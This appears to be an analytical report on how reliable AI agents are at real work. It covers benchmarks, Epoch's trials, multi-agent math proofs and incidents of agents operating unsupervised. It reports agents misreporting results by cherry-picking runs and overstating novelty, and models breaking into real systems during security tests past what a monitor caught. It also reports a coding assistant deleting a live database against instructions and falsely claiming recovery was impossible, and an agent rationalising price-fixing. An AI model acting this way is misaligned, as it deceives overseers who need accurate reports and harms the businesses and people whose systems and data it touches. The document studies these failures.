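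The same arithmetic applies to Cotra's idea that agents might divide a very large project among themselves. A year of work, or 2,000 hours, could be split into 25 pieces of 80 hours each. If every piece has to be right and nobody checks them, the agents need a 97.3% success rate on each piece to have an even chance of finishing the project. Both the 50% and 80% horizons therefore overstate how long each piece could be.

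Checking an agent's work along the way greatly reduces how reliable it must be at each step to finish a long task. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Left alone, it would finish a 40-hour task about 13% of the time. If a reliable test followed each hour's worth of work and the agent could retry a failed part once, with the same chance of success, it would finish about 90% of the time. Retrying helps less if the agent is likely to fail the same part again.

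Many long tasks also lack such a test. An agent that designs an evaluation for METR may build on a poor idea for days before a researcher reads the result.

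## Does success in tests carry over to real work?

Most tests of AI agents supply everything an agent needs for a task and score the result by a fixed rule. But in real jobs, employees often have to find out what their manager wants, depend on busy colleagues, and produce work whose quality no program can measure.

### How a job differs from a test

A manager might ask the retailer's agent for "the usual summary of last month's refunds". In a test, the instructions would name the files and list the required columns. At work, the agent has to find an earlier summary and notice that it leaves out disputed refunds, which is an unwritten practice. It also has to work out what the summary is for, because a manager looking for fraud needs different details from one preparing a budget. If a figure is missing, the agent must ask the warehouse, and the only person who knows it may be on holiday.

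A manager who receives an AI-written summary has to read it to check whether it is any good, and benchmark scores leave out the time this takes. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) therefore separates technical capability from productivity. A benchmark can establish technical capability under stated conditions, but productivity has to be measured inside an organisation.

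Benchmark designers have a practical reason to leave out such difficulties. They favour clean tasks with definite answers because they want to run their tests quickly and often, according to *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Even a very realistic benchmark may be a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI built GDPval with hundreds of experts, using work tasks from across the US economy. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, graders compared the models' work with human experts' work without knowing which was which, and spent about an hour on each question. The human experts won narrowly at first. The models lost mainly for formatting results badly or not following instructions exactly, rather than for making things up. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 had caught up with the experts, but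 Epoch AI still saw little effect on the economy.

That doesn't prove GDPval wrong, since companies take time to adopt any new tool. But GDPval measures individual tasks, and a job consists of many. One Useful Thing gives the example of a professor who teaches, does research, writes, fills out annual reports and supports students. A model could match experts on several of these tasks and still be unable to do the job.

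Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give two more reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is. Developers sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark. Designers also tend to set a benchmark's difficulty by what earlier models could not do, so a rising score shows that models have improved, but not how close they are to the standard an employer expects.

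### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch's first trial, in February 2026, was informal. Its researcher Anson Ho picked three pieces of real work and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an agent to do it. All three attempts failed:

- Claude Code rebuilt the web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. The page worked, but many of its predictions were very different from those of the original.
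- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. Ho sent back about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems and created others, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again from scratch.
- ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, copied the main text of an article into the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

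Ho gave AI a chance of only 5% or 10% of succeeding at each task by the end of the year.

Epoch ran a larger trial in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models each attempted 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

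Epoch graded the results against the lists of requirements it applies to its staff. A score of 100% on a task would mean Epoch was content to hand that task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, with an average of 65%.

The 65% is the share of requirements met, not the share of tasks completed. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so they were not necessarily two-thirds of the way to doing the work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

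In one of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial run before a full study. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could write, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, although its own settings had caused them.

An automatic test could easily have missed this error, because the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers. To find it, a reader of the report would have to ask why so many answers were missing. People make similar mistakes. Lawsen argued, among other things, that Apple's puzzle study had counted output limits as failures of reasoning. But an employer would expect a researcher to look into the missing answers before drawing conclusions from them.

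Claude Fable 5.1 failed at a design task for a different reason. It saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a graph crowded with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same assignment made a clean, simple chart. The examples showed the style without stating its rules, so the model had to infer them, much as an agent would have to infer Patel's taste in video editing.

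Working on a computer for a long time was probably not the main difficulty. Mantell and Stewart also report that GPT-6 Astra played *Slay the Spire* by clicking through the game on screen for long stretches without help, and won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. It won only 17% at the hardest setting, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. But it is always clear whether a player has won the game, whereas nobody had told the models exactly what would make a graph good enough for Epoch.

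Epoch removed one task from the trial because AI can already do it. Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for employees. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best benchmark results at the time therefore did not guarantee acceptable work at one small research organisation.

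Pass-or-fail grading can hide progress, since a model could go from meeting 65% of the requirements to 95% and still fail. The test was also harder in one respect than a new employee's job, because a new employee can ask questions and hand in a second draft. Ho's forty comments show that feedback doesn't always help, but they went to a much older model. Epoch is also an unusual employer, because its work is largely research and explanation. An insurance office might have more tasks like the basic charts.

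Still, Ho's low forecasts look reasonable so far, although the later trials used different tasks. Over the same months, AI progress in mathematics and on METR's software tasks was much faster than well-informed forecasters had expected.

### Larger tests of office work

Three benchmarks from late 2026 include some of the difficulties of a job and are large enough to give a success rate.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Leading scores |
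|---|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | 100 everyday tasks with short requests and untidy files | The agent completes the whole task | GPT-6 Astra 62.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4% |
| ORGWorld | 56 simulated nine-hour workdays | The agent completes every duty and does nothing prohibited | Claude Fable 5.2 69.6%, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4% |
| GDPx | 206 professional tasks in 11 fields | Varies by field, with no partial credit in law and finance | GPT-6.2 Astra 19.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 16.4% |

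The OpenClaw Foundation released ShellBench on 24 November. In this test, agents receive brief requests and have to find what they need among emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The test covered 13 models and five harnesses. Even with the best models, agents failed to complete about four tasks in ten.

Leaving out important information was the most informative kind of failure, and it played a part in 51% of the failed tasks. In 87% of those cases, the agent had already found the information, so about 44% of all failed tasks involved something the agent found and then left out. Better search would not fix these omissions, because the agent misjudged what the user needed to know.

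GPT-6 Astra's results also depended heavily on how many attempts the testers counted. Its score fell from 75% to 49% when they repeated the tasks two more times. Its average was 62.5%, so it probably completed 75% of the tasks at least once in three runs and 49% all three times. If every run had an independent 62.5% chance of success, it would have completed only 24% of the tasks all three times, so here too the failures cluster on particular tasks.

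OpenClaw makes one of the five harnesses, so it has an interest in how they compare. Someone else therefore needs to confirm the finding that Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, was slightly less accurate than the open-source ones. That interest gives less reason to doubt the failure rate of the leading models, because OpenClaw's own product depends on such models.

ORGWorld comes closest to simulating a job. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), each of its companies has nine workplace systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent must handle routine requests while working with several departments on a larger project, and new tasks can arrive during the day. Programs check the outcome, and the agent fails the day if it neglects a single duty or takes a single prohibited action.

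The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, passed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%), while 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than a fifth of them.

Such strict scoring can make a competent agent look careless. If a day contained 20 duties and the agent handled each one correctly 98.2% of the time, it would pass only about 70% of its days. Many human employees occasionally forget things too, so the score is more informative when compared with a human score under the same rule. The score also counts forgetting to book a room the same as sending confidential files to the wrong person.

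Counting prohibited actions fixes a weakness in some other tests, where agents can pass tasks while breaking safety rules. EconoTimes had earlier reported that some agents did this in ShellBench.

The tasks in GDPx are much harder. The research company SemiAnalysis built it around fields where it expects the most advanced models to be most valuable, such as chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) criticises GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from the US government's list of occupations. It argues that AI's effects will be spread unevenly across the economy, so a test of the best models should concentrate on the work where they matter most.

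That is a sensible way to keep track of the best models, but it makes the 19.3% a poor estimate of how often an AI agent would succeed at ordinary work. A task also counts as failed when a safety filter stops the model from attempting it, which sometimes happens in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. SemiAnalysis therefore publishes a second ranking that leaves out those three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance. This ranking is a better guide to what the models could do if nothing blocked them, though the main one is more useful to a biologist who needs an answer.

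The highest score on GDPx rose quickly, from 12% at its release on 1 November to 19.3% by 26 November. AI systems have also become faster and more accurate at operating computers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Claude Fable 5.2 completed about 60% of the tasks in ShellBench, passed 70% of the days in ORGWorld and scored 16% on GDPx. These figures can all be right, because a model has no single success rate at work. An employer needs a test that resembles the job and counts as a failure anything that would cause trouble in that job.

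### Research as a test of open-ended work

Research has many of the features that make a job hard to test. A researcher has to choose an idea, build it, decide whether disappointing results mean the idea is bad, and know when to stop. Whether AI can do research also affects how fast AI will improve.

Epoch's InnovationEval tests agents on the whole process. The agents had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method.

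Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 invented a method comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. That share fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that broke the rules of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

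Both agents nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so keeping only the best can make a useless method look good. If the typical random variation (the standard deviation) is one point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the method's true level.

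The agents' working notes show that both recognised the problem. Claude Fable 5 wrote that its repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. The reports also overstated how new the agents' methods were. Epoch could not tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, someone has to check every result, and in this kind of research a thorough check may mean rerunning expensive experiments.

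Knowing the method wasn't enough to solve the task either. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the best score with a partial version of SDPO, which it did not credit, and Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also fell short of the original result.

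The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because SDPO is a successful, published invention, and researchers rarely publish the many projects in which they try for months to beat a strong method and fail. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours of computing time, and some of them might also find nothing. That would not excuse the misleading reports, because an honest researcher who found nothing would say so.

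InnovationEval also covers only one invention so far, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. But its main result agrees with other evidence. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers in the trials that Kapoor and colleagues drew on, and METR's researchers found no use for the evaluations that models designed. These teams used different tasks and judges, so a flaw in one test cannot easily explain all three results.

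### What happens when people use AI at work

All of these tests measure whether an agent can do the work alone. But most people use AI as an assistant, and the best way to find out whether it helps them is a randomised trial, in which researchers decide at random when people may use it.

METR tested AI tools from early 2025 in a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Salman and colleagues report that the developers took 19% longer when they had access to AI, although they had expected to be faster.

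The result is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable. The setting was also unfavourable to AI, because people who know a project well need less help and know many things about it that an assistant doesn't. But the developers' misjudgement of the effect is still relevant. If skilled people can expect a tool to save them time when it actually slows them down, their impressions are not enough to show that it helps.

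Raw estimates from METR's later study suggested that newer agents do speed developers up, but METR could not say by how much because of problems with who took part and how working time was measured. Such problems are hard to avoid once a tool becomes popular. The developers who gain most from AI may refuse to join a trial in which they might have to work without it, which makes the estimate too low. Hours are also hard to count when a developer starts an agent on one task, works on another and comes back later.

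Even an accurate measurement of the time AI saves would not show how much it is worth. Salman and colleagues point out that people shift towards tasks that AI makes faster. A developer might use AI to build ten small tools in an afternoon that would once have taken two weeks. But nobody would have spent two weeks on those tools before, so they were probably worth much less than two weeks of work.

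METR's first trial is a reason to be cautious about testimony from enthusiastic users. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra and used more than 20 billion tokens on every practical task its writers could think of. It described the model as part of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". That may be true of many engineering tasks, and the writers had far more experience with the model than a benchmark run provides. But they did not compare their work with and without the model, and people who know a tool well may steer it away from its weaknesses without noticing.

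People also use language models for work outside software. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using them almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use the models for tasks including reviewing literature, writing and coding. Scientists who keep using a tool presumably find it helpful, and they are well placed to notice bad results in their own field. However, usage figures can't show how much time the tools save or whether the science is any better. They are also consistent with models doing many parts of a biologist's job without any model being able to do all of it.

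### The value of partial success

A defender of AI could accept all these failures and reply that an imperfect draft can still be useful. If an agent does two-thirds of a task in a few minutes, a person can do the rest.

Whether the draft saves time depends on how long it takes to check. Let h be the time a person needs to do the task by hand, c the time needed to check the agent's result, and q the share of results that are good enough to use. If the person discards each bad result and does the task by hand,

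average time with the agent = c + (1 − q) × h

The agent saves time only if c is less than q × h.

Suppose a report takes eight hours to write by hand, and an agent produces an acceptable one half the time. A person checks each report and rewrites the failures by hand. If checking takes one hour, the average time per report is 1 + 0.5 × 8, or five hours, so even this unreliable agent saves three hours. If checking takes five hours because someone has to trace every figure to its source, the average is nine hours, one more than writing the report without the agent.

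When a task is short, checking an agent's work can take as long as the agent saves. Suppose an employee needs three minutes to decide a refund and two minutes to check the agent's decision. If the agent is right 60% of the time and the employee redoes the wrong decisions, each refund takes 3.2 minutes on average, slightly longer than without the agent. If the agent is right 90% of the time, the average falls to 2.3 minutes.

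Epoch's experience fits this pattern. A person can recognise a bad chart at a glance, so an agent that succeeds "most of the time" is already worth using. This also suggests that Hong and colleagues are too strict when they say AI has had a small economic effect because 65% is not enough. A result that meets 65% of the requirements can still save time if the missing parts are easy to see and repair. Ho's article did not save time, because finding and fixing its dozens of small errors took more effort than writing a new article.

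Some errors are much harder to notice than others. A manager may notice a wrong total in a refund summary, but would have to read the original emails to discover a missing complaint. The omissions in ShellBench are therefore more serious than their number suggests. The exaggerated reports in InnovationEval are worse still, because they looked like successes. A reviewer who checks too quickly saves time but misses such errors, and the formula counts that as a gain unless someone later accounts for the harm the errors cause.

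The price of running the model is often a small part of the total cost. In ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.01 per run and GPT-6.1 Sol 17 cents, with almost the same accuracy. For an employee who costs $40 an hour, a dollar pays for about a minute and a half of checking. A cheaper agent may not save money if its results take longer to check or are more often useless. When Salman and colleagues compared two harnesses on 23 prompts, the lighter one, NanoBot, did at least as well with fewer resources on 18 of them. But both harnesses failed on ten of those 18, so NanoBot's only advantage there was that it used fewer resources.

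Agents that only partly succeed are already valuable when people review their work, and probably very valuable when that work can be checked quickly, as with charts or code that has good tests. But partial success does not justify removing the reviewer. As agents take over more tasks, people may spend a growing share of their day checking the results and doing the work that agents still do badly. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast. Even if AI wrote better interview questions than the staff, the host would still have to understand the answers and think of a good follow-up while the guest was talking.

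## What agents have done with little supervision

In 2026, developers left agents to work for days on large mathematical projects. They also discovered that some agents had broken into real computer systems while nobody was watching. The strength of each case as evidence of independent action depends on who set the goal, who checked the result and how often people stepped in.

### Three mathematical projects

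| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups | Navier–Stokes problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Axiom Math | OpenAI |
| Task | Write a known proof in Lean | Write a known proof in Lean | Solve an open problem |
| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | About 10,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 88 hours, then 17 hours for the Lean version |
| Human part | Short comments on priorities | A plan, then direction by staff | Choice of problems, moving agents, passing on ideas |

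Anthropic's agents had to write out every step of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, including steps that mathematicians skip and older results that nobody had yet put into Lean. They did not have to discover a proof, because Andrew Wiles had published the first correct one in 1995. A team led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has worked on a formal proof since 2024 and has funding until 2029.

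A small team at Anthropic set the goal of formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic reports that one researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave the mathematical guidance in occasional instructions, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon.

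The 11 days do not include several failed attempts, in which the agents made some early progress but lost track of the state of the project and stopped working well together. The team solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's group at Columbia University. It divides a proof into small statements and records how they depend on each other, so that any agent can find an open statement to prove. People did little during the successful run, but they had changed the harness before it began.

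Lean gave the agents constant, exact feedback on their proofs, but it could not show that a statement they were trying to prove was false, so other agents usually checked each statement first. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that a particular case was fine. Another agent computed that case and found a counterexample.

The agents also reported their result carefully. The platform had checked each piece separately, and when a team member asked whether the proof was complete, an agent described it as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". Over the next two days, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems and built them as a single project. Two outside checking tools then accepted the proof. The agent's answer is very different from the exaggerated reports in Epoch's InnovationEval, but it may not be typical, because Claude chose most of the excerpts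 that Anthropic published from the run.

The proof did worse on qualities that Lean does not check. In Claude's assessment, it is not readable as mathematics, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. After one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair. Mathematicians can still trust the theorem, but a company that received software in this state would have to maintain it.

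Axiom Math's project was larger and had more human direction. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that mathematicians have found every finite simple group fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians "directed swarms of dozens of AI agents" to write the proof in Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 human contributors in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* and show the plan they gave the agents at the start.

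The agents could not simply translate the published proof. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, as well as many minor errors. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the finished proof works around. Because mathematicians and agents worked together, the project is better evidence of what a well-directed team can do than of what agents can do alone.

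### How OpenAI steered 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in finite time, a breakdown called a singularity. OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's staff began work on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They gave agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove that singularities never form and others to prove that they can.

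Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them this solution. Staff also switched the agents to a version of the model that had been trained further, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

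OpenAI gives no count of these interventions. They were probably few compared with the 2.7 million messages the agents sent while solving the problem, but they included the decisions a research director would make, such as when to abandon one problem for another. The result shows that agents can do extremely hard research under such direction, but it is weaker evidence that they could have managed the project themselves.

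Lean seems to have played a smaller part here than in the other two projects. OpenAI describes the Lean version as a separate step, which GPT-6 Astra completed after the agents had found their proof. The agents could run code, but on this account they did not rely on Lean to check each step. They must have been fairly good at judging their own reasoning, unless GPT-6 Astra repaired serious mistakes during the Lean step.

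About 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had released AI-assisted solutions to several related problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to build a singularity by combining infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution on its own. Their solution needed an irregular outside force, whereas the prize problem requires a smooth one. Both AI-assisted teams appear to have overcome that obstacle.

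Buckmaster says that the pair put their drafts into Codex throughout their project. OpenAI recognises their priority on the Euler result and denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before its release. It "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine reports a statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. The two sides also disagree about their private conversations over credit, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* notes that no independent process has tested their accounts.

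If the model did learn from the pair's drafts, the result is weaker evidence that it can find new ideas. Either way, the agents had access to a stored copy of the internet and built on a published strategy that few specialists had adopted. The 88 hours were therefore only the last stage of several years of research, done mostly by people.

### Break-ins during security tests

Developers test whether models can attack computers through exercises in which the models must find a secret piece of information on a simulated network. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during such exercises. Anthropic set the task, and an outside partner built the exercises. The models worked without human intervention for about 10 to 34 hours per run.

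The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The consequences varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
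- An internal research model broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise, but stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

The open connection let the models reach real systems, but it does not explain why they continued. In July, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way favoured continuing and by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

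Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the same evidence without the rest of the run. When researchers edited the run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran parts of the incident.

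Nobody stopped the runs at the time. Anthropic found the incidents later by searching old transcripts, and it found the January case involving Opus 4.6 only in August. It reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

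These incidents are poor evidence about office work, because the exercises asked the models to attack computers and the usual safeguards were off. The instructions also didn't list which systems the models were allowed to attack, though a careful human tester would have asked before attacking a real company. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time, which is better but still high. In the original incidents, the persistence that long tasks require made the harm worse.

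### A health portal and a deleted database

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay would have been much more serious if the agent had done lasting damage, because the government could not have limited harm it didn't know about.

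In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using Replit's coding assistant to build an application. Although he had told it to make no more changes, it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. The assistant then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

Lemkin set the goal, checked the results and talked to the assistant throughout, so it had more supervision than the agents in the mathematical projects. That did not prevent the deletion, because the assistant could change the live database without approval. Telling an agent not to take an action is much weaker protection than blocking the action. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

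### Running a shop

Unlike Mollick's business experiment, *Project Vend* (2025) involved a real business. Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put an older Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. To try to make a profit, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people at Andon Labs did the physical work.

The shop lost money in its first month or so. The model sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers, and the business mostly stopped losing money. People still had to catch some mistakes. For instance, the agents were ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts.

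The shop's profits are a fairly objective test, but profits can hide bad conduct. Anthropic reports that in a later business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had previously called the practice unethical. Price-fixing tends to raise profits, so an owner who looked only at the accounts might have thought the agent was doing well.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

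News reports cover an agent that deletes a database, but not the thousands of agents that left one alone. Like the success rate of OpenAI's mathematical model, a failure rate needs a count of all the attempts:

failure rate = runs with a failure ÷ all runs in which it could have happened

A hundred incidents in a year would be a failure rate of one in 200 tasks if agents had attempted 20,000 tasks, and one in ten million if they had attempted a billion.

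In Anthropic's searches, the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. The later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, but the wider search included many tests that had nothing to do with attacking computers. Neither figure measures how often models break into real systems when an exercise gives them the opportunity.

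The UK AI Security Institute's tests come closer to measuring that rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the safeguards. If the runs were independent, the true rate for this exercise could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. The result doesn't imply a similar rate for tasks such as refund decisions, because the institute had asked the model to attack a network.

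Failures can also be undercounted. Anthropic would have reported one fewer incident if it had not found the missing transcripts in August, and most companies do not search millions of records for damage nobody has complained about.

### When one severe case is enough

A single incident can disprove a claim that an agent never exceeds its permissions or that a safeguard always works. It can also change whether the agent is worth using, even if such incidents are extremely rare.

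Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and saves $2 on each, or $200,000 in total. But once in every million requests, on average, it destroys customer records, which costs the retailer $5 million. The expected loss is 0.1 × $5 million, or $500,000 a year, so the agent costs more than it saves. In about nine years out of ten, though, the retailer would see only the savings. Testing a few thousand requests would almost certainly not reveal the risk, so a well-documented case at another company might be the retailer's best warning.

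A mistake by an AI agent has wider implications than the same mistake by a person, because every copy of a model has the same weights. An employer can replace an employee who deletes a database, but the tendency that caused a model's mistake may be present wherever companies use that model.

But a severe case does not rule out all unsupervised use if someone can limit what the agent can do. Anthropic believes the four break-ins would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. The retailer could let its agent read customer records but not delete them, and have the payment system reject any refund above $50, so that an occasional wrong decision would do little harm. Anthropic mistakenly thought its exercises were isolated, so the retailer would also need to test its limits before relying on them.

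## When a benchmark score can be trusted

Before choosing an agent, the retailer would probably look at its scores on published benchmarks. A score can be too high or too low, and the retailer couldn't tell which from the number alone. Some of the best-documented errors come from coding tests, because AI companies use these tests to advertise their models and OpenAI has audited two of the tests.

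SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem reported on GitHub. It changes the code without seeing the tests that will grade its changes. A program then runs one group of tests to check whether the problem is fixed and another to check whether anything else has broken. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software developers had removed unclear and faulty tasks from an older collection. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

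### Answers the models had already seen

The tasks and their solutions are public, and many developers train models on public code. The test questions or answers can therefore end up in a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

A model can benefit from remembering only part of a solution. One task required a new setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that this setting had appeared in a later version of the software, and it solved the task. This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible.

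OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, over up to 15 turns. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and of the human solution, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled solutions. All three models must have seen some of the tasks in training. But the exercise does not show how many points this added to their scores, because they might have solved those tasks without having seen them.

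Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after the end of its training data gives a better idea of how much memorization raises them. In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes. The model regularly solved easy problems added before 5 September 2021 but none of those added later. Such a sharp difference is hard to explain except by memorization. The method needs a constant supply of new questions, since each generation of models trains on more recent text.

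### Tests that reject correct answers

OpenAI also checked whether the tests were fair by auditing 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", but that name was not in the task description. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

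OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found about 82 faulty. It chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, so the high fault rate among them does not show that most of the benchmark is faulty. The 82 tasks are 16% of the full benchmark, and this is a minimum because the other 362 may contain faults too. Even that minimum is well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*.

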